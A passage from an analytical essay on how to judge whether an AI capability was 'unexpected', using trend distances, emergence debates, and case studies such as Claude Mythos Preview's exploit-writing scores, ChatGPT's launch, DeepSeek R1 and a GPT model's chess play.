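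Outside tests gave similar but less dramatic results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

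AISI then received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anyone comparing the two companies' models in spring 2026 therefore needed to know which version of Mythos Preview had produced the results.

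### Months ahead of the trend

To turn scores like these into a degree of surprise, an analyst can calculate how early the model arrived. Suppose the best models' scores have followed a straight line, s = a + bt, where t is the time in months. A model that scores s at time t is then ahead of the trend by

distance = (s − a)/b − t

If an index stands at 140 in January and rises by 1 point a month, it should reach 150 in November. A model that scores 150 in April is 7 months ahead of that trend.

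Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and compared the result with a straight line through scores since early 2025.

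Combining the scores relies on the same rising curve that test designers use for capability. The analyst looks for the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores, which lets the analyst compare models that took different tests. But the curve is nearly flat at the top, where a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to about as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 75%. A small error in a high score therefore becomes a large error in months.

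According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal at first partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests then available. The gap appeared when researchers published harder ones. Another reason was that some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The 7-month figure refers to the version that Anthropic gave to the Glasswing organisations in April.

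*How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis published about four weeks after the announcement, reached a very different estimate. It pooled the cyber tests that were public at the time and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th-percentile estimate of 2.6 months. It put GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which version was tested. The AISI and Microsoft results used in the lower estimate, 0.75 months, were for the early version. The rest of the disagreement seems to come from different readings of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats these similar scores as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because it considers the test far from its ceiling. Epoch AI suspects that the test is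 essentially at its ceiling, since its instructions don't make clear that only the specified flaw counts and leading models cause some crash in at least 95% of cases. If Epoch AI is right, the similar scores are weak evidence of which model is better. Epoch AI's estimate also used the later version's results and the new tests, so it deserves more weight, but 0.75 months was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early May.

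The formula can exaggerate a lead when progress on a test has stalled, because b is then close to zero and any improvement converts to a large number of months. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had barely moved for nearly a year, and *How good is Mythos?* calculates that Mythos Preview was ten months ahead on it. The model scored 93.9% even though at least 16% of the test's problems were faulty, so memorised answers may account for part of the lead.

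The size of the lead also depends on how models are dated. The same analysis dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. Each month between its announcement and general release would shorten the lead by a month.

Surprise relative to a trend also depends on which models make up the trend. For general ability, as opposed to cybersecurity, Anthropic's system card compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier models. Anthropic found that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break in the trend line, and warned that the error bars were large. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a lead of 5 to 7 months from the same chart. When it uses all developers' models on Epoch AI's public index, its estimate falls to about 1 month, with a range from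 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Only this last comparison shows where the model stands relative to the field, since a model can be far ahead of its own family because the family had fallen behind.

Even with careful measurements, how surprising a result seems depends heavily on when the trend line was estimated. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

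Suppose the best model could handle one-hour tasks in November, and a new model could handle four-hour tasks five months later. Task length would have doubled twice, which should have taken 16 months under the November trend, so the model is 11 months early. It is only 4.4 months early under the February trend, where two doublings should have taken 9.4 months. The February figure was an internal estimate, so people outside AISI could hardly have used it as their baseline at the time.

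AISI's measurement was also close to its upper limit. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The results clearly show that the model beat the trend, but they give only a very rough estimate of by how much.

### Whether seven months is unusual

A lead of 7 months is surprising only if models usually stay close to the trend line. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months expresses uncertainty about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The interval excludes zero, so the model was probably ahead, but to say how unusual its lead was, an analyst also needs to know how far earlier models typically were from the trend.

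The table gives the probability that a model would be at least this far ahead of the trend, with the surprisal in brackets, for three invented spreads. It assumes that distances from the trend are normally distributed.

| Usual spread (standard deviation) | At least 7 months ahead | At least 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.02% (12.1 bits) | 6.7% (3.9 bits) |
| 4 months | 4.0% (4.6 bits) | 23% (2.1 bits) |
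| 6 months | 12% (3.0 bits) | 31% (1.7 bits) |

Mythos Preview's 7-month lead would be an extreme outlier if the spread were 2 months, but about one model in eight would have a lead that large if the spread were 6 months. If "unexpected" means a probability of 5% or less, a 7-month lead qualifies only when the spread is below about 4.3 months. GPT-5.5's 3-month lead, which is also the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, doesn't qualify in any row.

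The 12.1 bits in the top row is also too high, because few models ever hold the lead and the spread is therefore a rough estimate. If the spread was estimated from only five earlier models, allowing for this by using Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution raises the probability from 0.02% to about 1.2%, which reduces the surprise to 6.3 bits.

People also tend to calculate the distance from the trend for models that already look remarkable. With a spread of 4 months, any one model has a 4% chance of being 7 months early, but there is a 34% chance that at least one of ten independent models will be. Someone would therefore have good reason to be surprised by Mythos Preview if they had picked it in advance, but much less reason if they picked it out of ten models because of its scores.

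Another possibility is that the trend line has become steeper, in which case later models will also appear ahead of the old trend. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump in general ability, raises the same two possibilities.

The evidence since April suggests a single jump, at least for Anthropic's models. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was almost exactly on the old trend line for general ability, and Mythos Preview owed its lead to its greater size. In June, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, as only modestly better on tasks such as writing exploits. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 says that it meets or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's cyber tests. A lead over the trend shrinks if later models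 improve more slowly than the trend. For example, if the improvement from April to June was worth one month of ordinary progress, a 7-month lead would have fallen to 6. These comparisons cover only one company's models, so they can't show whether the whole field has sped up.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The 7-month lead is mainly about exploits. For finding flaws, the closest prior art was much closer.

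Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software by February. The 22 it found in Firefox were more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. AISLE, a security company that uses models from several developers, had been finding flaws with its own system since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

After the announcement, AISLE's founder, Fort, tried to show that even small, cheap models could find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder to find. One small model identified the full chain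 of errors, while another labeled the code "robust".

These tests gave the models a lot of help, though. Fort gave them the right function and told them what it did and which values came from the network. Some prompts contained hints, such as to consider what happens when a number grows so large that it wraps around. In a program with 10,000 functions, pointing to the faulty one gives log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information, and finding it is most of the work. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

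Fort acknowledges all this, and replies that a well-designed system narrows the search before it calls the model. His later test is more damaging. When he gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three reported a flaw in every run, and only one recognised in every run that the code was safe. A model that reports a flaw in both versions hasn't distinguished them. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a user checking a program with 10 faulty functions among 10,000 would have to sort 10 real flaws from 999 false ones.

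Other evidence is better because it uses models with tools. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a study in which Vidoc Security connected two public models to a coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found another flaw, in software that checks security certificates, in all three runs. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos replicated Mythos-type findings with Opus 4.6 and a smaller Anthropic model, using software he had built to manage them. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), security practitioner Venables says that companies without access to Mythos found "a ton of vulnerabilities" by running public models on their own code.

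Reproducing a flaw after Anthropic had announced it is still easier than finding it first, so the most useful test is curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This is only one project, and earlier scanners may have left little to find, but that would itself suggest that earlier models were good at finding flaws.

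Reported flaws, on the other hand, rose sharply. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. That much extra searching would have raised the total even if the model were no better than its predecessor. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

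| | Finding flaws | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | More than 500 unknown flaws | 2 working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands more, but only one minor flaw in curl | 181 working Firefox exploits |
| Distance from trend | No suitable test | About 7 months ahead (Epoch AI) |
| Result under this standard | Largely expected | Unexpected if the usual spread is below about 4.3 months |

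The two skills overlap. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. A modest gain in finding flaws could therefore still save defenders a lot of work.

Separating the skills also helps make sense of conflicting accounts of what experts expected. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, says that a large fraction of his colleagues considered Mythos "pretty much what was expected". That is plausible for finding flaws, but they said so after the announcement, so hindsight may have shaped their views. Swire himself named a new risk, that known flaws would become easier to turn into exploits, and this is the skill at which Mythos went well beyond the trend.

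### Steady averages and sudden abilities

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying trend is steady. Suppose a model adding large numbers gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right 0.80¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. When accuracy per digit rises to 95%, that figure rises to 60%. The average number of correct digits has gone from 8 to 9.5, which looks like gradual progress, but a user who needs exact sums would say that the model had suddenly learned to add.

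In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion.

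Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. With enough test questions, they also found that smaller models were sometimes right, though a short test would have scored them at zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

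This reply explains the jumps, but they still matter. A payment with nine of ten account digits right goes to the wrong account, and an exploit that almost works does nothing. Whether a jump was expected depends on what people were tracking, since it could have been predicted from the accuracy per digit and the number of digits, but not from exact-answer scores alone.

AISI's network attack illustrates the effect. If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attack ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps, as for Opus 4.6, implies a success rate of 95.3% per step, and an average of 22, as for the early Mythos Preview, implies 97.6%. That small difference should raise the share of completed attacks from 22% to 46%. In the actual tests, Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 10 attacks and the early Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10. On these assumptions, Opus 4.6 had about a 9% chance of failing all ten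 times, so luck may partly explain why Mythos Preview was "the first model to finish". *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6's best attempt had already reached step 28.

The same arithmetic makes the Firefox result look more sudden than the underlying improvement was, but that improvement was still large. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, its success rate was 0.7%, against about 72% for Mythos Preview. If the exploit takes ten equally hard steps, the success rate per step rose from 61% to 97%, so failures at each step became about twelve times rarer. With more steps, that factor would be larger.

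Another of Anthropic's tests shows that the gains were uneven. Anthropic ran each model on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. The number of level 5 crashes rose from 0 to 10. Zero in 7,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%, so Opus 4.6 may have had a slight ability to take complete control, but the rate for Mythos Preview was 0.14%. Extrapolating from the number of less severe crashes would not have predicted the ten complete takeovers.

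Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The threshold at which an ability appears can still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a task at which the models were still guessing. This extra training made the ability appear in smaller models, and the more examples they used, the smaller the model that showed it. They extended this pattern back to zero examples to estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability without the extra training.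 On the tasks they studied, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the ones they had tested. That range is short, since developers have often increased computing power by more than that between generations, but the method would let an informed specialist record a prediction of some abilities that would otherwise seem sudden.

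## Cases where the public and the specialists were surprised by different things

None of the four standards refers to the general public, yet people often call a capability unexpected because it astonished the public. This can mislead, because specialists may have already recorded what amazes everyone else, as happened with the Bengali broadcast, the TaskRabbit lie and, on a far larger scale, the launches of ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1. Two abilities of OpenAI's language models, step-by-step reasoning and chess, instead startled people who work with such models, while the public hardly noticed.

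### ChatGPT and the model behind it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. According to Willison, a million people signed up in the first five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives an estimate of 100 million users in January. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports more than 30 million after two months, citing two people who knew the company's numbers. Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

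The technology behind ChatGPT was older than the reaction suggested. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. It used almost the same method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions. Trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it towards the preferred answers.

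Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability, but ChatGPT was easier to use and quicker to identify what a user wanted.

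ChatGPT gave skilled users few new capabilities. Someone who knew how to word the opening of a text so that GPT-3.5 would continue it usefully could already get much of what the chatbot offered. ChatGPT made that skill unnecessary. There may also have been some real gain, because Liam Fedus, who helped make ChatGPT, said the added conversational data had a big positive effect. But most of what amazed the public in December had been available to programmers since the spring or earlier.

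OpenAI's staff were surprised too, but by the number of users. Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at the company, told Heaven that people who work with these models every day forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders. Leike said he still did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

These recollections come from three months later, so hindsight could have influenced them, but other evidence supports them. On launch day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. Willison also quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn and revived it only after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored by it".

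The staff had reasonable grounds for low expectations. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had recently flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another recent system, Galactica, after three days. ChatGPT's popularity was very surprising after these failures, although its ability was unsurprising given GPT-3.5, the closest earlier system.

People outside OpenAI had tried ChatGPT before launch. Leike mentioned external groups that tried to make it misbehave, and an early-access programme for trusted users. Agarwal said that the unwanted outputs were all things GPT-3.5 also produced, and Schulman remembered that beta testers liked it. So the pre-release tests found nothing new in what the model could do, but they gave a better hint of its reception than the staff's mood did. All this comes from OpenAI employees, however, and an outside tester's own dated report would be much better evidence.

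Language models also surprised specialists in 2022. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes a forecasting competition from the summer of 2021. Experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. By the summer of 2022, the actual scores were well above the consensus forecast for 2024. This was months before ChatGPT appeared, and few members of the public saw the results. The two tests did not measure conversation, so we can't use the forecasts to calculate a surprisal for ChatGPT itself.

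### DeepSeek R1 and the cost of training

Public surprise can rarely be measured precisely, but in January 2025 the stock market provided a measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a free assistant. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, the assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store by the following Monday. That day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost just under 17% of its market value, or $593 billion, the most any company had ever lost in one day.

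A share price records what investors expected on a given day and can't be revised afterwards, so the next day's price shows how far they changed their minds. By that measure investors were very surprised, but the change was in their expectations of Nvidia's future profits. They worried that a cheap model threatened the companies that dominate AI, and that worry was more about costs and competition than about what R1 could do.

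DeepSeek had released the base model, V3, about a month earlier. R1 added a second stage of training to it. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called V3 the real innovation and wrote that people should have noticed it when it came out, as Anthropic did.

He also argued that V3's cost was unremarkable. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes the calculation. On his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year. V3 was also worse than the leading American models, by an amount that he put at a factor of about 2 in training cost. If t is the number of years since the American models and w is the allowance for lower quality, then

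expected saving = 4ᵗ × w

Dario Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek-V3 came about a year after the American models he compared it with, and he put it about a factor of two behind them on the scaling curve, so he concluded that it would be "on trend" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much. BGR quotes a related estimate from the same essay, that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older at a good deal less cost, though nowhere near the ratios people had suggested.

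The result depends heavily on w, the allowance for V3 being weaker than the American models, which is Amodei's own judgment. If V3 had been as good as those models, w would be 1 and the trend would predict only a fourfold saving. An eightfold saving takes a year and a half at this rate, so V3 would have been six months early. Amodei considered a w of 2 generous to DeepSeek. If he was right, the true w was larger and V3 was even less surprising.

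This argument calls for caution because Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was writing in favour of export controls on chips. He also published the calculation after the market had fallen, and it is easy to pick a trend line that fits a known result. But a steep fall in the price of using AI was visible beforehand. Altman wrote in February 2025, in a post that Willison quotes, that the price per token had fallen by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Those prices were public, so an investor could have checked them before January. The price of using a model can fall faster than the cost of training one, so these figures support the general direction of Amodei's argument but not his figure of 4.

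In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that many of the mistaken reactions came from people who had not followed the technology and were paying attention because the developer was Chinese. He guessed that some had matched the low price to a stereotype about goods made in China. His explanation is speculative, but it fits the timing. The cheap Chinese model V3 came out in December, and the sell-off came only after R1 and a popular free app.

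Some specialists were struck by a different part of the release, a model called R1-Zero that DeepSeek trained by trial and error alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted that view and asked whether the big laboratories had already known the method would work or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. Outsiders cannot tell without the laboratories' internal records. If the laboratories had known, R1-Zero surprised outside researchers but not the few hundred insiders who already knew the method worked and were not free to say so.

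### Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3

Long before R1, people discovered that GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, solved more hard problems when they asked it to reason step by step. Bowman writes that this discovery came only several months after OpenAI had made GPT-3 widely available, so its developers apparently didn't know about the ability when they released the model. He adds that they apparently discovered only after training that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. In his view, these two abilities made GPT-3 the first modern large language model.

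The designs of GPT-3 and its two predecessors hardly differed. The main change was scale, since GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first GPT. Developers could use little computation to predict how scale would affect a model's average prediction error. OpenAI later did so for GPT-4, using small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But developers could not predict which skills would appear, and Bowman compares investing in a larger model to buying a mystery box.

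The claim that OpenAI was surprised rests on its developers' silence about the effect. Bowman worked at New York University and Anthropic, so he was not reporting from inside the company. For the discovery, he cites four papers published between 2021 and 2023 and a survey by the writer Gwern Branwen of unpublished reports. He does not say who noticed the effect first, or cite an OpenAI document from 2020 that lists what the company knew. The developers' silence is stronger evidence than usual that they were unaware, because a company selling access to a model has good reason to tell customers about a free way to get better answers.

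A later survey, from the spring of 2022, did record specialists' general expectations. In it, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important practical problems would require structure designed in by experts, such as rules of grammar. About half of the field therefore still doubted that larger models of the same design would be enough. The survey did not ask about step-by-step reasoning, so it shows researchers' general expectations but not how likely they thought this discovery was.

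The public had little opportunity to be surprised. As Heaven notes, OpenAI had not pitched any of the models before ChatGPT to ordinary users. Programmers used GPT-3 by calling it from their own code. A better score on mathematics problems is also hard to turn into a news story.

### A text model that plays chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues whatever text the user gives it. On 18 September Slatton (2023), a programmer, reported that it could play chess at a rating of about 1,800. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score

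1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91.

Slatton had recorded his expectations unusually clearly. He had earlier tried to build a chess player out of GPT-4, expecting it to reach a rating of about 1,000, but it lost badly even to an engine that looked only one move ahead. In that attempt, he had described the board and asked the model to reason. He instead gave the new model the header of a grandmaster game in the standard notation for recording games, followed by the moves so far, and let it continue the record. It readily beat a version of the chess program Stockfish whose rating he estimated at 1,700.

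Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, told readers they should be very surprised that a language model could play chess. Computers had been better than people at chess for at least 25 years, he explained, but their designers had always programmed in the board, the pieces and the goal. The language model had to work out where the pieces stood from a list of moves. Carlini had long doubted that language models could keep track of a world in that way, and he found losing to one surreal.

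Someone who did not know this background would have seen a fairly weak chess program. Stockfish at full strength is rated above 3,500, nearly twice as high. The result surprised only people who knew what kind of system was playing, which may be why interest in it stayed mostly among programmers and chess enthusiasts.

The claim held up when others measured it properly. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had several OpenAI models play hundreds of chess games on a budget of $100. He estimated each model's rating from the strength of its Stockfish opponents and the share of points it won.

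| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Rating, counting those games as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 439 | 16% | 1,696 |
| GPT-4 (chat version) | 94 | 32% | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat version) | 30 | 93% | Too few legal games |

In 53 of the 70 games where the first model made an illegal move, it wrote down a win for White instead of a move, nearly always when it was playing Black and usually when it was losing. Acher notes that one could read this as resigning. Leaving out the games with illegal moves raised the model's rating to 1,743, and his overall estimate was 1,750, give or take 50. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,696 should take about 90% of the points from one rated 1,305, so the chat version of GPT-4, a newer and supposedly better model, would have lost heavily to the first model.

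The prompt's mention of famous players mattered less than people suspected. When Acher replaced the header with one for a more ordinary tournament, the rating barely changed. *ChessGPT* (2023), an earlier project that trained language models on chess texts, similarly reports that its models made little use of the players' ratings in the prompt. Letting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct choose less likely continuations mattered more, lowering its rating from 1,742 to 1,519.

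Carlini also tested whether the model was playing from the position alone. He took positions from real games and constructed bizarre but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model did only half as well after the bizarre sequences. The bizarre moves may have led it to imitate weak players, or it may have lost track of the pieces. An ordinary chess program's play would not have depended on how the position arose.

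### What OpenAI knew about the chess

Much of the specialists' surprise depended on an assumption about the training data. Carlini described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a model designed just to write English text. When someone asked Slatton how much chess was in the model's training data, he said nobody outside OpenAI knew.

Three months later, OpenAI gave part of the answer in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which states that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all between players rated 1,800 or higher. OpenAI did not say there whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had the same data, so it is unclear whether that model played at about 1,750 because it had learned to imitate such players. The chat version of GPT-4 played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher thinks training for conversation was probably to blame, though he could not rule out the prompt or the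 data.

If specialists had known about the games, they could have compared the model with more similar earlier ones. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes language models trained on records of up to 2.19 million games played by people rated above 2,000. Acher had examined a similar specialised version of GPT-2, which played standard openings well but then quickly blundered. That history makes it unsurprising that a model trained on game records can play some chess, but it does not make a rating of 1,750 look likely. As with Bengali, the training data can explain the skill without showing how well people expected the model to perform.

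OpenAI was probably less surprised. Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, had already written on social media that GPT-4's rating was around 1,800, adding that he didn't think anyone had published this. Slatton believed him only after trying the new model. Somebody at the company had also chosen to keep only games between strong players, which suggests they cared how well the model would play. The ability was unexpected under a listing standard, because an employee's reply on social media is not product documentation, but OpenAI's staff may well have expected it.

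The result did not become a trend among later models. Willison (2024) wrote in November that no other company's model had shown any talent for chess, and he thought OpenAI's training data explained the difference. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, o3 on a low setting, was better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611. In *Game Arena* (2026), which has its own rating scale, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1,325 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236, although both were among the best general models of their time.

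The newest general models are much stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports that a specialised model, Queen, reached 2,697 on a scale tied to the chess website Lichess. Queen would be expected to score 97.4% of the points against one leading general model and 94.6% against another, which by the Elo formula puts those two at roughly 2,070 and 2,200. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than the official ones that Acher used, so the improvement since 2023 is smaller than it looks. Chess strength evidently depends at least as much on what a developer trains for as on general progress. A forecaster who extended a trend in general ability would have predicted chess strength too low at first and then, for most models, far too high.

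### The four cases against the four standards

| Case | Developer's documentation | Independent tests before release | Expert forecasts | State of the art and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's conversation | Expected: described at launch | Expected, if OpenAI's account of the tests is right | Open, although models had already beaten forecasts on two other tests | Expected: the same basic models were available for almost a year |
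| DeepSeek R1 | Open: the December release covered only the base model | Open | Open | Cost expected on Amodei's figures; the training of R1-Zero disputed |
| Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3 | Unexpected, on Bowman's account | Open | Open | Unexpected: the ability set GPT-3 apart |
| Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unexpected: apparently nothing published | Open | Open | Unexpected against general models, less so against models trained on chess |

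"Open" means that none of the people quoted above cites a record that would settle the matter, though one may exist. Most of the open entries are in the columns for tests and forecasts. A relevant forecast is especially unlikely to exist for step-by-step prompting, because nobody knew to ask about it. For DeepSeek, a dated estimate of training costs from before December 2024 would be better evidence than any of the commentary that followed the crash.

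In both cases that surprised the public, the reaction came after the ability, by almost a year for ChatGPT's underlying models and about a month for DeepSeek's. People reacted when a free and convenient product appeared, so the date of a public sensation is a poor estimate of when a capability arrived. Public indifference is also poor evidence that nothing has happened. The public missed both chess and step-by-step reasoning, even though step-by-step reasoning turned out to matter far more.

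These four cases cannot show how often the public and the specialists disagree, because they were chosen for that disagreement. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits alarmed the public and was also well ahead of the trend. A fair estimate would need a list of releases compiled by someone who did not know how either group had reacted.

Public surprise is evidence of how many people are about to use a model. Agarwal told Heaven that OpenAI already knew about problems such as bias and the ease of getting round ChatGPT's refusals, but that ChatGPT's popularity had made them critical. The company had judged GPT-3.5 safe enough on the basis of far fewer users. It was roughly right about what the model could do but badly underestimated how many people would try to make it misbehave.

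## Whether one standard can serve reporting, blame and warning

People usually call a capability unexpected because they want the label to have some consequence. A regulator may want a prompt report, an injured person may want to know who was at fault, and a researcher may want to warn that nobody can predict what the next model will do. These different purposes explain much of the disagreement among the four standards.

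The standards also differ on what a gap in the record means. A capability missing from the system card counts as unexpected under the documentation standard, but the forecast and trend standards give no result if no forecast or trend covers it.

### What each purpose needs

A duty to report needs a test that one party can apply within days, using records it already has. Of the four standards, the developer's documentation fits best. An employee can compare an event with the current system card in an afternoon, while outside tests or a panel of forecasters would take weeks. The drug-safety rule works this way, but companies can distort it by listing too much or too little.

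A more serious problem is that a listed capability can still hurt people. Suppose a card correctly states that a model helps beginners write working malware, and someone then uses the model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The card had already listed this capability, so a rule based only on surprise would not require a report.

Whether a developer is at fault depends on what it knew or should have found. Establishing what it knew requires internal test results and messages as well as public documents. Independent tests are the best evidence of what it should have found. If an outside team discovered the capability in a week with ordinary tools, the developer could have done the same. Rival products are also evidence, because a developer has good reason to test for anything its competitors' models can already do.

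Published codes of conduct may also set a minimum standard for developers. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI developers as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects them to test for foreseeable harms. A developer that skipped such tests would have trouble excusing the result as a surprise.

Using independent tests to judge fault can be unfair to developers that cooperate, because letting outsiders examine a model creates evidence that can later be used against its developer, while refusing creates none. One answer is to treat refusal as a failure to look. Tests run after the harm are a poor substitute because the testers know what they are looking for. A fairer check would give the old version of the model and a list of a dozen abilities to look for to a team that hasn't heard of the incident, just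 as Betley and colleagues mixed real results with invented ones.

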